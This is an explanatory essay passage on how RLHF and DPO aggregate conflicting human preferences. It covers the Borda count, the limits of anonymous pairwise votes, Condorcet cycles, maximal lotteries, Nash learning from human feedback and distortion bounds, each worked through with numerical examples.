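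This is why the low-income students have so little influence in the college example. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think the compression is always bad, though, because catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Random choices soften the effect, since people are then more likely to vote for a response the more they prefer it. They don't remove it, as Shirali and colleagues show with an example about the length of summaries. Three groups of equal size have these utilities:

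| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average utility but the highest Borda score. With a choice sharpness (β) of 1, as in the original example, they win only 50.3% of comparisons on average, against 49.8% for each of the others. If τ is 0.1 and all three lengths start out equally likely, the trained policy writes medium summaries only 36% of the time. But if everyone always chooses the summary they prefer, medium summaries win 67% of their comparisons, and their share of the policy's output rises to 99.8%. This mismatch between utility and Borda score matters most when people vote consistently, so collecting less noisy votes from the same people would make the problem worse.

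### How the choice of responses affects the ranking

Unlike average utility, the Borda score depends on which other responses the voters saw, because it is an average over opponents. With the five voters, suppose the developer samples A and B equally often and varies how often C appears. A scores higher than B when C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled responses, because A narrowly beats B. Above a fifth, B scores higher because it does much better than A against C.

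Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a much smaller change is enough. Half of the users value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average utility, 5 against 4.5 for the first and 4 for the third. When the third response makes up 2% of the sample and the other two share the rest equally, the second response ranks highest. Raising the third response's share to 4% makes the first response rank highest, even with unlimited votes.

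The reversal happens easily because the first two responses are almost tied, with the second winning 50.2% of their direct comparisons. The first beats the third 57% of the time, but the second beats it only 52% of the time, so even a few appearances by the third response can put the first ahead. The rewards of the top two are nearly equal at both settings, so the resulting policy would barely change. In the five-voter example, by contrast, the candidates are far enough apart that the choice of responses has a large effect.

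How consistently people choose can also affect which response ranks first. When Shirali and colleagues sampled the three responses equally often, the first response ranked first, but halving the choice sharpness put the second ahead, even though the users' utilities stayed the same.

They also tested the idea on a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers estimated the utility of each of the four possible answers, from "very likely" to "not at all likely", for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. With equal sampling, the third answer had the highest Borda score, although each group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability from some answers to others changed the Borda winner.

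The researchers selected this question, though they report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys. The respondents described their own plans instead of comparing chatbot answers, and the utilities depend on an assumed model of choice. The example shows that realistic divisions of opinion can produce these reversals, but not how often the reversals occur in training data.

Developers usually sample the responses from a version of the model itself, so what that model tends to write affects which answers count as good. If the model produces one answer in many slightly different wordings, other answers are compared with it many times.

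### The case for Borda and the case against it

Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options. All five voters rank B first or second, while two rank A last. Someone who wants a chatbot to avoid answers that a large group strongly dislikes might well prefer B.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue instead that a model should return the majority's favourite, and they object that adding a third option nobody ranks first can change the winner. Their objection rests on independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that whether a group ranks A above B should depend only on how its members rank those two. The economist Kenneth Arrow made it one of the conditions in his theorem on the impossibility of a perfect voting system.

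Maskin (2024) defends Borda against this objection in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. He argues that the third option is relevant because its place in a ranking is evidence of how strongly someone prefers one of the other two. If a person ranks C between B and A, their preference between B and A is probably stronger than if the two were next to each other. He proves that this holds on average whenever we know nothing in advance that distinguishes the options.

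For example, suppose each person's three utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. On average, the highest is 0.75, the middle one 0.5 and the lowest 0.25. Three of the five voters prefer A to B by an expected 0.25 each, and the other two prefer B to A by an expected 0.5 each. B then has a higher expected average utility than A, 0.60 against 0.55, so the Borda count picks the right option.

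Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition, which allows the group's ranking of A and B to depend also on how many options each person places between them. He proves that the Borda count is the only continuous rule that satisfies this condition and several mild ones, such as treating all voters alike and all options alike.

The argument is weaker for chatbot responses, because we often know something that distinguishes them. If C is B with a few words changed, anyone who prefers B to A will probably put C between them, however small the gap. The argument also covers only what is likely when we have no other information. In the college example, the company could find out that the grant matters far more to one group than its omission does to the other.

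Critics of the Borda count have long complained that it rewards bland options. Halpern and colleagues explain that a response most people find tolerable can beat a distinctive one that some love and others hate. The medium-length summary is an example. Creative writing seems especially exposed to this problem, because an inoffensive story may not delight anyone.

But a compromise doesn't always win. If two groups rank three answers in opposite orders and always vote accordingly, the middle answer has an average win rate of exactly 50%, whatever the sizes of the groups, and the larger group's favourite has a higher one. In the earlier example, where 70% of users preferred short answers and 30% preferred long ones, short answers won 67% of their comparisons and medium ones won 50%. Medium summaries won in Shirali and colleagues' example only because a third group liked them best.

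## What pooled votes cannot reveal

In general, no method can recover average utility from anonymous comparisons, because populations with different average utilities can produce exactly the same votes. So when the Borda score ranks responses differently from average utility, replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with another loss that uses the same votes may not correct the ranking.

### Two populations with the same votes

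Suppose a very large number of people compare responses A and B, and 60% of the votes go to A. Call a user's utility for A minus their utility for B the user's gap, so that a positive gap favours A. If the choice sharpness (β) is 1, a user with gap d chooses A with probability σ(d). Both of these populations fit the vote:

| Population | Gaps | Chance of choosing A | Votes for A | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
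| Uniform | 0.405 for everyone | 60% | 60% | 0.405 |
| Divided | 1 for 81.9% of users, −5 for 18.1% | 73% and 0.7% | 60% | −0.09 |

A has the higher average utility in the uniform population, and B has it in the divided one. A Bradley–Terry reward model puts A ahead by 0.405 in both cases, and more votes would only measure the 60% more precisely. (These gaps are too large for the 0-to-1 utility scale, but dividing them all by 5 and raising β to 5 gives the same votes.)

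The difference doesn't show up in the votes because the logistic curve flattens at large gaps. The minority in the divided population already chooses B 99.3% of the time. If its gap doubled from −5 to −10, the average gap would fall from −0.09 to −0.99, but A's share of the vote would fall by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

### Why no method can recover the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited anonymous comparisons, any method that always gives the same output for the same data must get the ranking by average utility wrong for some population.

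The proof uses two populations whose members always choose the response they value more. In the first, half the users prefer B by 3 units of utility and the other half prefer A by 1. In the second, half prefer B by 1 and half prefer A by 3. Both populations split their votes evenly, so the method has to give the same answer for both. B has the higher average utility in the first population and A in the second, so that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

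Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any continuous choice curve, including the logistic one, and to methods that only have to beat random guessing by a fixed margin. Their argument concentrates the same average preference in fewer and fewer people. Suppose the average gap is 0.1:

| Who has a preference | Their gap | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 user in 100 | 10 | 50.5% |
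| 1 user in 10,000 | 1,000 | 50.005% |

Everyone else is indifferent and votes at random. The average gap stays at 0.1, but the votes become indistinguishable from coin flips in any dataset of limited size. The same happens if the average gap is −0.1. To beat guessing in both cases, a method would have to name A more than half the time in the first and B more than half the time in the second, using effectively the same data.

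One might object that nobody has a utility gap of 1,000. Limiting utilities to between 0 and 1 does help, because a sufficiently one-sided vote then settles the question. The hardest case to detect is a minority that prefers B by the full 1 against a majority with a milder preference for A. For logistic choices, this gives the largest share of the vote that A can win without having the higher average utility:

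| Choice sharpness (β) | Largest share for A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% |
| 5 | 63.3% |
| 20 | 82.8% |

If β is 5, a 64% vote for A proves that A has the higher average utility, but a 60% vote leaves open which option does. This uncertain range widens as β rises, meaning as people choose more consistently. Halpern and colleagues report that the worst-case loss in average utility also grows with β, and that the ambiguity disappears only if the chance of choosing A rises linearly with the gap in utility between A and B.

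### Two answers from the same person

Asking each user the same question twice helps to separate lasting disagreement from error, and it also distinguishes these two populations. If each user answers independently both times, the two answers match 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time in the uniform population and about 68% of the time in the divided one, because minority users almost always give the same answer twice.

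Shirali and colleagues use this to correct DPO. Let d̄ be the average gap and V the variance of the gaps. Near d̄, the logistic curve is approximately

σ(d) ≈ σ(d̄) + σ′(d̄) × (d − d̄) + ½ × σ″(d̄) × (d − d̄)²

Averaging over users removes the middle term, because deviations from the average cancel out. The pooled win rate P is therefore

P ≈ σ(d̄) + ½ × σ″(d̄) × V

Standard training leaves out the last term. When A has the higher average utility, σ″(d̄) is negative, so variation in people's preferences lowers A's win rate towards 50%, and standard training underestimates A's lead in average utility.

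To estimate V, let J be the share of users who choose A both times, which is the average of σ(d)². Then J − P² is the variance of users' chances of choosing A. Near d̄, a small change in a user's gap changes this chance by σ′(d̄) times as much, so

V ≈ (J − P²) / σ′(d̄)²

Putting this into the formula for P leaves d̄ as the only unknown.

Suppose half the users have a gap of 1.5 and half have a gap of −0.5, so the true average is 0.5. A wins 59.8% of the votes, which standard training turns into a gap of 0.40. The correction gives 0.50.

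The correction fails badly on the divided population, where it raises the estimate from 0.41 to 0.63 although the true average is −0.09. The approximation holds only for gaps close to the average, and a gap of −5 is far from the average, on the flat part of the curve. With only two responses, the solution nearest the uncorrected estimate always increases the lead of whichever response has more votes, so the correction can't put the minority's choice ahead even when the minority's preferences are strong enough to outweigh the majority's. With more responses, it can change the ranking because it increases some leads more than others.

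In practice, nobody has to answer the same question twice. Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of different questions answered by the same person to predict the chance of each combination of answers. They then apply the model to two copies of one question. They also prove that minimising an average loss over anonymous votes, as most practical methods do, can't give a reliable estimate of V.

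One experiment applied the correction to three simulated groups of equal size, with 40 possible responses arranged in a circle. The best policy favoured responses around two separate positions, while DPO favoured those halfway between them. The corrected version of DPO favoured the same two positions as the best policy. Making the correction stronger than the theory recommends brought the policy even closer to the best one, which suggests that the approximation captured only part of the effect.

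### Votes from every type of user

A developer who knows which types of user exist could have a panel with one person of each type judge every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that the developer can then recover the average gap exactly from the panels that vote unanimously, if people follow the Bradley–Terry model and the types are equally common.

For one user, the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B is σ(d) / σ(−d), which equals e^d. For K users voting independently, the chance that all choose A divided by the chance that all choose B is therefore e raised to the sum of their gaps. Among unanimous panels, A's share is

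σ(K × d̄)

Suppose there are four types, three with a gap of 1.5 and one with a gap of −5. The average gap is −0.125, but A wins 61% of the pooled votes. Among unanimous panels, A wins 38%, which is σ(4 × −0.125). A developer who fits a reward to those panels and multiplies each reward gap by 4 in the loss recovers the average gap.

The drawback is that only about 1% of the panels are unanimous, so the rest go unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for losses that, like DPO's, train the policy directly and depend on the responses only through the probabilities that the policy and the starting policy assign to them. With four or more types, any such loss that reliably finds the best policy must ignore every split panel. This is because the loss must reach its minimum at the correct average for every possible combination of gaps, and using split panels would move the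 minimum for some combinations.

The researchers tested the unanimous-panel loss on Meta's Llama-3-8B, with three simulated types of voter who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The learned reward agreed with the true average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, up from 89.6% with pooled votes. When they trained the policy directly, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. But they had redrawn the simulated votes for each pair until all three types agreed, so these results leave out the effect of discarding data. Real panels would have to vote repeatedly on the same pairs, or the developer would lose most of the pairs.

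Fitting a separate reward to each type of voter and then averaging the rewards uses all the votes. Shirali and colleagues recommend this where feasible, but it requires training and storing several models.

### Choosing among three responses

Asking users to pick a favourite among three responses can reveal the spread of preferences, even if no one tracks which answers came from the same person. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, explain why choices between two responses are not enough. If half the users have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half, the votes on every pair split 50:50 however strong those preferences are, just as they would if no one had a preference.

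Suppose half the users value short, medium and long answers at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half value them at −2, 0 and 2. With β at 1 and the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to three options, their choices compare with those of indifferent users as follows:

| Question | Opposed groups | Indifferent users |
|---|---|---|
| Any choice between two | 50% each | 50% each |
| Favourite of three: short | 44% | 33% |
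| Favourite of three: medium | 12% | 33% |
| Favourite of three: long | 44% | 33% |

Few people in the opposed groups choose the medium answer, which gives them away.

Chidambaram and colleagues go further, using a theorem that Jeremy Fox and other economists published in 2012. If infinitely many users each choose once among three responses, a developer can recover the whole distribution of preferences, and therefore the average. This requires utility to be a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, with weights that vary between users. The features must also vary enough, including by very small amounts, and the prompts and responses people see must not depend on their preferences. Chatbot users write their own prompts, so ordinary chat data would often violate the last condition.

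The proof shows that two-way choices hide the spread of preferences, but not that they hide the average, because its opposed groups have an average gap of zero on every pair. Under the same assumptions, two-way choices can reveal the average. Suppose the developer finds another pair of responses that differ in the same way as A and B, but only a tenth as much. The divided population's gaps shrink to 0.1 and −0.5, where the logistic curve is almost straight, and B wins 50.2% of the votes. That lead would exceed two standard errors only after about 340,000 votes. Developers would also struggle to find such pairs, since a tenth of the difference in wording may not produce a tenth of the difference in utility.

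Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated users, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user made one choice among phrases from a personality test. With three-way choices, a training method that sorts users into groups predicted the choices of the two opposed personalities with 58.4% accuracy each, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% when users chose between two phrases. Accuracy for the third personality fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the personalities known reached 71% to 77%. Some of the gain from three-way choices may come from extra data, since the winner beats two phrases instead of one.

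According to MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences*, researchers at MIT proved that two-way comparisons provide no information about correlations between preferences, such as whether people who like one answer also tend to like another. Rankings of three options by large numbers of people do provide this information.

### Privacy and comparing people

The remedies differ in what the developer must store about users and in what it must assume about them.

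| Information collected | What the developer stores about users | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Two linked answers per person | A code shared by the two answers | Gaps close to the average, equal β |
| A vote from every type | Each voter's type | Types known in advance, equal β |
| One choice among three | Nothing | Utility built from known features, equal β |
| Many varied answers per person | A history of choices | Equal β |
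| Ratings of each response | Nothing | Everyone uses the scale alike |

A developer can link each annotator's answers using a random code instead of a name. With enough varied answers under one code, the developer can fit a reward to that person alone. But a long record of someone's choices on health, politics or religion could reveal a lot about them, and perhaps who they are. The first-order correction needs only two linked answers, so a developer could issue a new code after every second answer to avoid building up a history. Recording annotators' types can be more intrusive. In the college example, the company would have to ask students about their family income, and would have to know beforehand that income mattered.

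The assumption of equal β is harder to avoid. Apart from ratings, every method in the table infers how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose. A user with a gap of 1 and a β of 5 votes just like a user with a gap of 5 and a β of 1. The minority in the divided population might care intensely about B, or might care no more than anyone else but read the answers more carefully. If its members have a gap of −1 and a β of 5, the average gap is 0.64 in favour of A. Asking them again wouldn't help, because the two explanations predict the same answers to every question.

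If people always choose the response they value most, the consistency of their choices gives no information about how strongly they prefer it. Multiplying one group's utilities by ten would leave every choice and ranking unchanged, so even complete rankings can't identify the average utility.

Ratings measure strength of feeling more directly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward fitted to users' utilities by least squares equals the average utility, since the mean minimizes average squared error. Ratings can also supplement comparisons. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) mentions two ways to do this from work on HelpSteer2-Preference. One shifts the reward gap in the loss according to the stated strength of the preference, and the other gives strong preferences more weight. In each of Siththaranjan and colleagues' two evenly split populations,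 weighting votes by the gap between the user's utilities for the two responses would give the response with the higher average utility 75% of the total weight.

But people can use the same rating scale differently. Suppose the minority in the divided population has a true gap of −5, but its members cautiously rate B only one point above A. If everyone else's ratings match their gaps, the average rating again favours A by 0.64. Stretching each person's ratings to the same range would correct for cautious raters, but it would also erase real differences in how much people care.

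Developers could also record how long people take to choose. Halpern and colleagues cite research showing that response times can indicate how strong a preference is. Recording them takes no extra effort from users, but people also take longer when the answers are long or they are distracted.

Choices also can't show how well off one user is compared with another. Suppose one user values A and B at 1 and 0, and another values them at 2 and 2.5. A has the higher average utility, and its lowest utility is also higher, at 1 compared with 0 for B. Adding 10 to both of the first user's utilities changes nobody's choices, and A still has the higher average. But a rule that maximises the lowest utility now picks B, whose lowest utility is 2.5 compared with 2 for A. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, if a rule scores each response from users' utilities for it and such shifts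 never affect the ranking, the score must be a weighted sum of those utilities, such as the average, which weights all users equally.

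## Choosing by pairwise majorities

As the five-voter example showed, standard training can favour an answer that most people like less than another. One remedy is to train the policy directly against the whole table of win rates, which records how often each response beats each other response, instead of fitting a score. This is difficult because majorities can contradict one another.

### Majorities that form a circle

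Suppose three people rank three answers as follows:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but every answer loses to another by majority vote.

No reward model can represent these majorities, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) quantify the conflict in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. A win rate of two-thirds requires a reward gap of log 2, or 0.69, so the three gaps would add up to 2.08. But the gaps around a cycle always add up to zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every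 pair. With real data, random sampling variation then determines which answer the policy favours.

If the majority preferences have no cycles or ties, some set of rewards puts every pair in the order the majority prefers, as Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. But standard training won't necessarily find those rewards, as the example of the five voters showed.

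### How often cycles occur

If three people rank three answers at random, the chance of a cycle is 5.6% (12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings). Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, with three or more people and random rankings, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

A cycle among bad responses does no harm if one good response beats them all, so the chance of having a Condorcet winner matters more than the chance of a cycle. With three labellers, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses, so a hundred times as many responses make a winner about a tenth as likely. With an even number of labellers, it falls faster, roughly as one over the number of responses.

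These theorems are weak evidence about real users. If all rankings are equally likely, an unlimited population splits 50:50 on every pair, so the cycles come from chance differences in who is on a small panel, and another panel would produce different ones. The results also cover rankings that are not equally likely, within fixed limits, but real people's tastes have much more structure than that. Suppose everyone judges answers only by length and prefers whichever is closer to their own ideal. The median user's ideal length then beats every other length. Against a shorter answer, it wins the votes of the median user and everyone whose ideal is longer, who together form a majority. Against a longer answer, it wins the median user and everyone whose ideal is shorter, who are also a majority.

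Dong and colleagues studied three datasets of real preferences: ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot answers. They separated two reasons why a reward model fails to match pooled win rates. Either it can't tell some responses apart, or no single score fits the win rates. As they let the model distinguish responses more finely, the first error shrank and the second grew, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. This doesn't show that majority cycles are common, because a single score can fail to fit even without a cycle, as it did for the short, medium and long answers at the start.

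### A lottery that no answer beats

When every answer loses to another, we can choose among them at random. A maximal lottery is a random choice that no other choice beats in expected majority margin. The margin is the share of people who prefer one answer minus the share who prefer the other. According to Halpern and colleagues, Kreweras introduced the idea in the 1960s and Fishburn developed it in 1984.

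The calculation treats the choice as a game like rock, paper, scissors. Two players each pick an answer. The player whose answer the majority prefers gains points equal to the majority margin between the two answers, and the other player loses the same number, so the game is zero-sum. It is also symmetric, because both players have the same options and payoffs. A maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy for this game, meaning a way of picking answers at random that doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

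Suppose 40% of users rank the answers A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. The majorities form a cycle, with unequal margins:

| Contest | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 65% to 35% | 0.30 |
| B beats C | 75% to 25% | 0.50 |
| C beats A | 60% to 40% | 0.20 |

Let a, b and c be the probabilities of choosing A, B and C. The lottery must at least break even against each answer:

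- against A: 0.2c − 0.3b ≥ 0, so b is at most 0.667c
- against B: 0.3a − 0.5c ≥ 0, so c is at most 0.6a
- against C: 0.5b − 0.2a ≥ 0, so a is at most 2.5b

Since 0.667 × 0.6 × 2.5 = 1, these conditions can all hold only if each is an equality. So c = 0.6a and b = 0.4a, and because the probabilities add up to 1, the lottery chooses A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%.

Standard training would favour B, whose Borda score is 55%, against 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C. The lottery chooses B least often, because A beats B comfortably and the lottery doesn't choose C, which B beats, often enough to make up for it. The probabilities also don't match the sizes of the groups. B is the favourite of 35% of users but is chosen 20% of the time, and C is the favourite of 25% but is chosen 30% of the time.

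If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it. For the five voters, it always chooses A, whether or not C is an option. People who have no preference and vote by coin toss don't change the result on average, because their votes cancel out.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Munos, Valko and colleagues at Google DeepMind, applies the same idea to language models. The method replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. It then searches for a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy. The name comes from Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player gains by changing alone. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that, without a penalty for drifting, the result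 is the maximal lottery.

With the penalty, one policy π plays against another policy π′ for the payoff

win rate of π over π′ − τ × KL(π, π₀) + τ × KL(π′, π₀)

where π₀ is the starting policy and τ again sets the price of drifting. Each player pays for its own drift. The penalty also guarantees that there is only one equilibrium, which is the target of all the game-based training methods that *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) discusses. At that equilibrium,

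π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(w(y) / τ)

where w(y) is the win rate of response y against the policy's own responses. This is the formula for standard training with w in place of the reward. A reward stays fixed while the policy changes, but w moves with it. If the policy starts giving A too often, the win rate of whatever beats A goes up.

For the five voters, with all three answers equally likely at the start and τ at 0.1, the equilibrium gives A 64% of the time, B 31% and C 5%. With τ at 0.01, it gives A more than 99.9% of the time. Standard training gave B about 95% of the time with τ at 0.1. (The same τ restrains Nash learning more, because win rates can differ by at most 1, while fitted rewards can differ by any amount.)

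To train the policy, Munos and colleagues sample one response from it and another from an opponent, and use the preference model's estimate as the reward. In their main algorithm, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting policy, so they don't need to store earlier versions.

They argue that a preference model also depends much less than a reward model on which responses people compared. Showing C to the five voters more often raises B's reward above A's, but A still beats B 60% of the time. The choice of pairs still matters with limited data, because estimates for rarely compared pairs will be less accurate.

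The Nash policy should also change more gradually as the mix of users shifts. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of users whose majorities form a cycle. If one group makes up 32.3% of users and the other two make up 33.8% each, standard training with no penalty always gives one answer. If the first group grows to 34.3% and the others shrink slightly, it always gives a different one. The same shift moves the Nash policy's probabilities by only about a percentage point.

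### Experiments with language models

In 2023, Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used another model, PaLM 2 Large, to compare the summaries. Comparisons from a single AI judge can't show how well a policy serves people who disagree, so later experiments with a known population are more useful here.

In their 2025 experiment on a model's favourite colour, Maura-Rivero and colleagues also trained a copy of the model with self-play preference optimisation, a method from the same family as Nash learning. They added a simulated population whose majorities form a cycle.

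| Simulated population | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Five voters, three colours | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| Five voters, green left out | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three voters in a cycle | One arbitrary colour almost always | Each colour about 33% of the time |

The majority chose blue in the first two rows. The results show that the training procedure can find the lottery in this simple setting, but it may not do so when the answers are paragraphs and the preference model must estimate most of the win rates.

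### The smallest loss anyone can guarantee

A majority's favourite may have a low average utility. The loss can be measured as the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. In the college example, the best answer had an average utility of 0.54 and the majority's choice had 0.42, a ratio of 1.29. Gölz and colleagues use a method's distortion, which is the largest such ratio over all populations in which utilities lie between 0 and 1 and everyone has the same choice sharpness (β). A method with a distortion of 2 can deliver as little as half the best achievable average utility.

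Some distortion is unavoidable, because anonymous votes can't identify average utility. Suppose β is 5 and one of many possible answers is special. About 32% of users value the special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 68% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.2.

The special answer wins exactly half its comparisons, because its supporters nearly always choose it and everyone else chooses it 27% of the time. Every other pair is also split 50:50, since nobody prefers one ordinary answer to another. Every win rate is therefore 50%, and a method that uses one comparison per user can only pick the special answer by chance. With enough answers, it will almost always pick the wrong one and deliver an average utility of 0.14 instead of 0.32, a ratio of 2.3.

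If the majority cares less about the ordinary answers, and the minority shrinks to keep the votes even, the ratio rises towards

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is 2.53 when β is 5 and very close to β/2 when β is large. Gölz and colleagues proved that no method using one comparison per user can guarantee a lower distortion, even with unlimited users. Nash learning attains this limit exactly. The Borda count, which standard training follows when nothing limits the policy's drift, has a weaker guarantee:

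| Choice sharpness (β) | Nash learning | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 100 |

Borda's exact distortion is unknown. For large β, Nash learning's distortion is about β/2, while Borda's is at least about twice that, or β, and at most its square, or about β²/4.

As a practical example, Gölz and colleagues suppose that a user would choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time. That makes β about 4.6 and Nash learning's distortion 2.34, so users would get at least 43% of the best achievable average utility.

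### Bounding the curve with straight lines

The proof for Nash learning is short. If the logistic curve were a straight line, average utility could be calculated from win rates. The curve lies between two straight lines, so win rates still put bounds on average utility.

Take β = 5 and a user whose utility for one response exceeds their utility for another by d, where d is between 0 and 1. The user's chance of choosing the better response exceeds 50% by an amount between

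0.493 × d and 1.25 × d

The upper line touches the curve at d = 0, where the curve is steepest. The lower line joins the curve's values at d = 0 and d = 1. It follows that, for any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

chance of choosing the response worth u − ½ ≤ 1.25 × u − 0.493 × v

If u is larger than v, this follows from the upper line. If u is smaller, it follows because the chance is below ½ by at least 0.493 × (v − u).

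The right-hand side is now a straight-line expression in u and v, so we can average it over all users. Let N be the average utility of the Nash policy and M the highest average utility of any policy. Then

win rate of the Nash policy over the best policy − ½ ≤ 1.25 × N − 0.493 × M

No policy beats the Nash policy more than half the time, so the left-hand side is at least zero. Therefore M is at most 1.25 / 0.493 = 2.53 times N. Nash learning doesn't have to find the best policy for this bound to hold, because the bound only requires that the best policy not beat the Nash policy more than half the time.

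The Borda winner may lose to the best response head to head. We know only that it does at least as well as the best response, on average, against the sampled responses. Gölz and colleagues therefore have to apply the same argument twice, comparing each of the two responses with the sampled ones, and each comparison introduces a factor of 2.53.

### When the policy has to stay close to its starting point

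Standard training can do far worse when it limits how far the policy may drift. Suppose β is 10 and users have these utilities:

| Users | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.98% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.02% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 1.00 |

Suppose also that C appears in the comparisons 25,000 times as often as A or B. The rewards for A and B then depend almost entirely on how often they beat C. Both nearly always lose, but B wins 0.025% of the time because of its few supporters, and A wins 0.022%. B therefore gets a slightly higher reward, although 73% of people prefer A to B.

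This wouldn't matter if the policy could move to C, which has the highest reward. But suppose the starting policy produces A and B equally often and C almost never. The limit on drift then keeps the policy from producing C often enough to matter, so it shifts toward B instead, whose average utility is 500 times lower than A's. Gölz and colleagues prove that losses of this kind can grow exponentially with β. If the two responses in each pair aren't drawn independently, the loss has no upper limit. In all these cases, Nash learning keeps its guarantee of about β/2 relative to the best policy that drifts no further from the starting policy.

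The example needs an enormous mismatch between the responses people compare and the ones the starting policy writes. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers. They analyse standard training with reward clipping, which caps extreme rewards. In a representative case, the distortion of this method is about β × B, ignoring logarithmic factors, where B is a limit on the natural logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities in the two distributions. If no response is more than 1,000 times as common in one as in the other, B is 6.9. With no mismatch, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. According to the paper's lay summary, differences between users don't usually make RLHF break down.

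This weakens the case for replacing standard training. The mismatch should be small for developers who collect votes on responses from a recent version of their own model. It is a greater concern for those who train on forum answers or on comparisons of other companies' models.

### Public leaderboards

Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to visitors' choices and ranks AI models by their fitted strength, so its ranking has the same weaknesses as a reward model. Suppose β is 10 and 70% of prompts are casual questions, for which visitors value model X's answers at 0.6 and model Y's at 0.5. The other 30% are coding problems that only Y can solve, so X's answers are worth 0 and Y's are worth 1. X wins 51% of the comparisons and ranks first, even though its average utility is 0.42 and Y's is 0.65.

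Gölz and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, another model on the list could have about β times the average utility of the top-ranked one. They are also concerned that Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, because the ranking can be very sensitive to which models are paired. They ask whether maximal lotteries or the Copeland rule would be more reliable. Either might help with the effects of uneven matching, but neither would help in this example, because X wins a majority. Separate rankings for casual questions and coding would reveal the problem.

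### How large the losses are in practice

Distortion describes the worst possible population, and the loss in real populations may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured the loss on two datasets, using ratings in place of utilities. One dataset contained 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. The researchers simulated one comparison per person, trained on those comparisons, and tested the results on ratings they had held back.

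Each reported ratio is for whichever group of users fared worst, counting the whole population as one of the groups. With β at 4, Nash learning's average ratio was 1.27 for the coffees and 1.32 for the answers, compared with a theoretical upper bound of 2.07 for the population as a whole. There is no theoretical bound when the simulated people always choose the option they rated higher, but even then the ratios were only 1.28 and 1.36.

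But a low ratio is possible without any training. Serving all four coffees equally often gave the worst-off group a ratio of 1.12. Nash learning raised average utility across the whole population but lowered it for several groups. Both datasets have only a few options, and the second has no human raters.

### Objections to Nash learning

Some people will dislike a chatbot that settles disagreements by lottery. Chatbots already choose their wording partly at random, but two users who ask the same question about a controversial subject might not expect opposite answers. Defenders can reply that when majority preferences form a cycle, no alternative has better support. Standard training also makes an arbitrary choice in that case, and then gives everyone the same answer. When there is a Condorcet winner, as we'd expect for most factual questions, the lottery always picks it.

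That reply undercuts another argument for the method, made by Liu, Long and colleagues, that mixing answers preserves minority preferences. If 60% of people prefer one answer to every other, a maximal lottery gives that answer every time, and the other 40% never get the one they prefer. Minorities benefit only when majority preferences form a cycle, and even then the probability of getting their preferred answer needn't match their share of the population.

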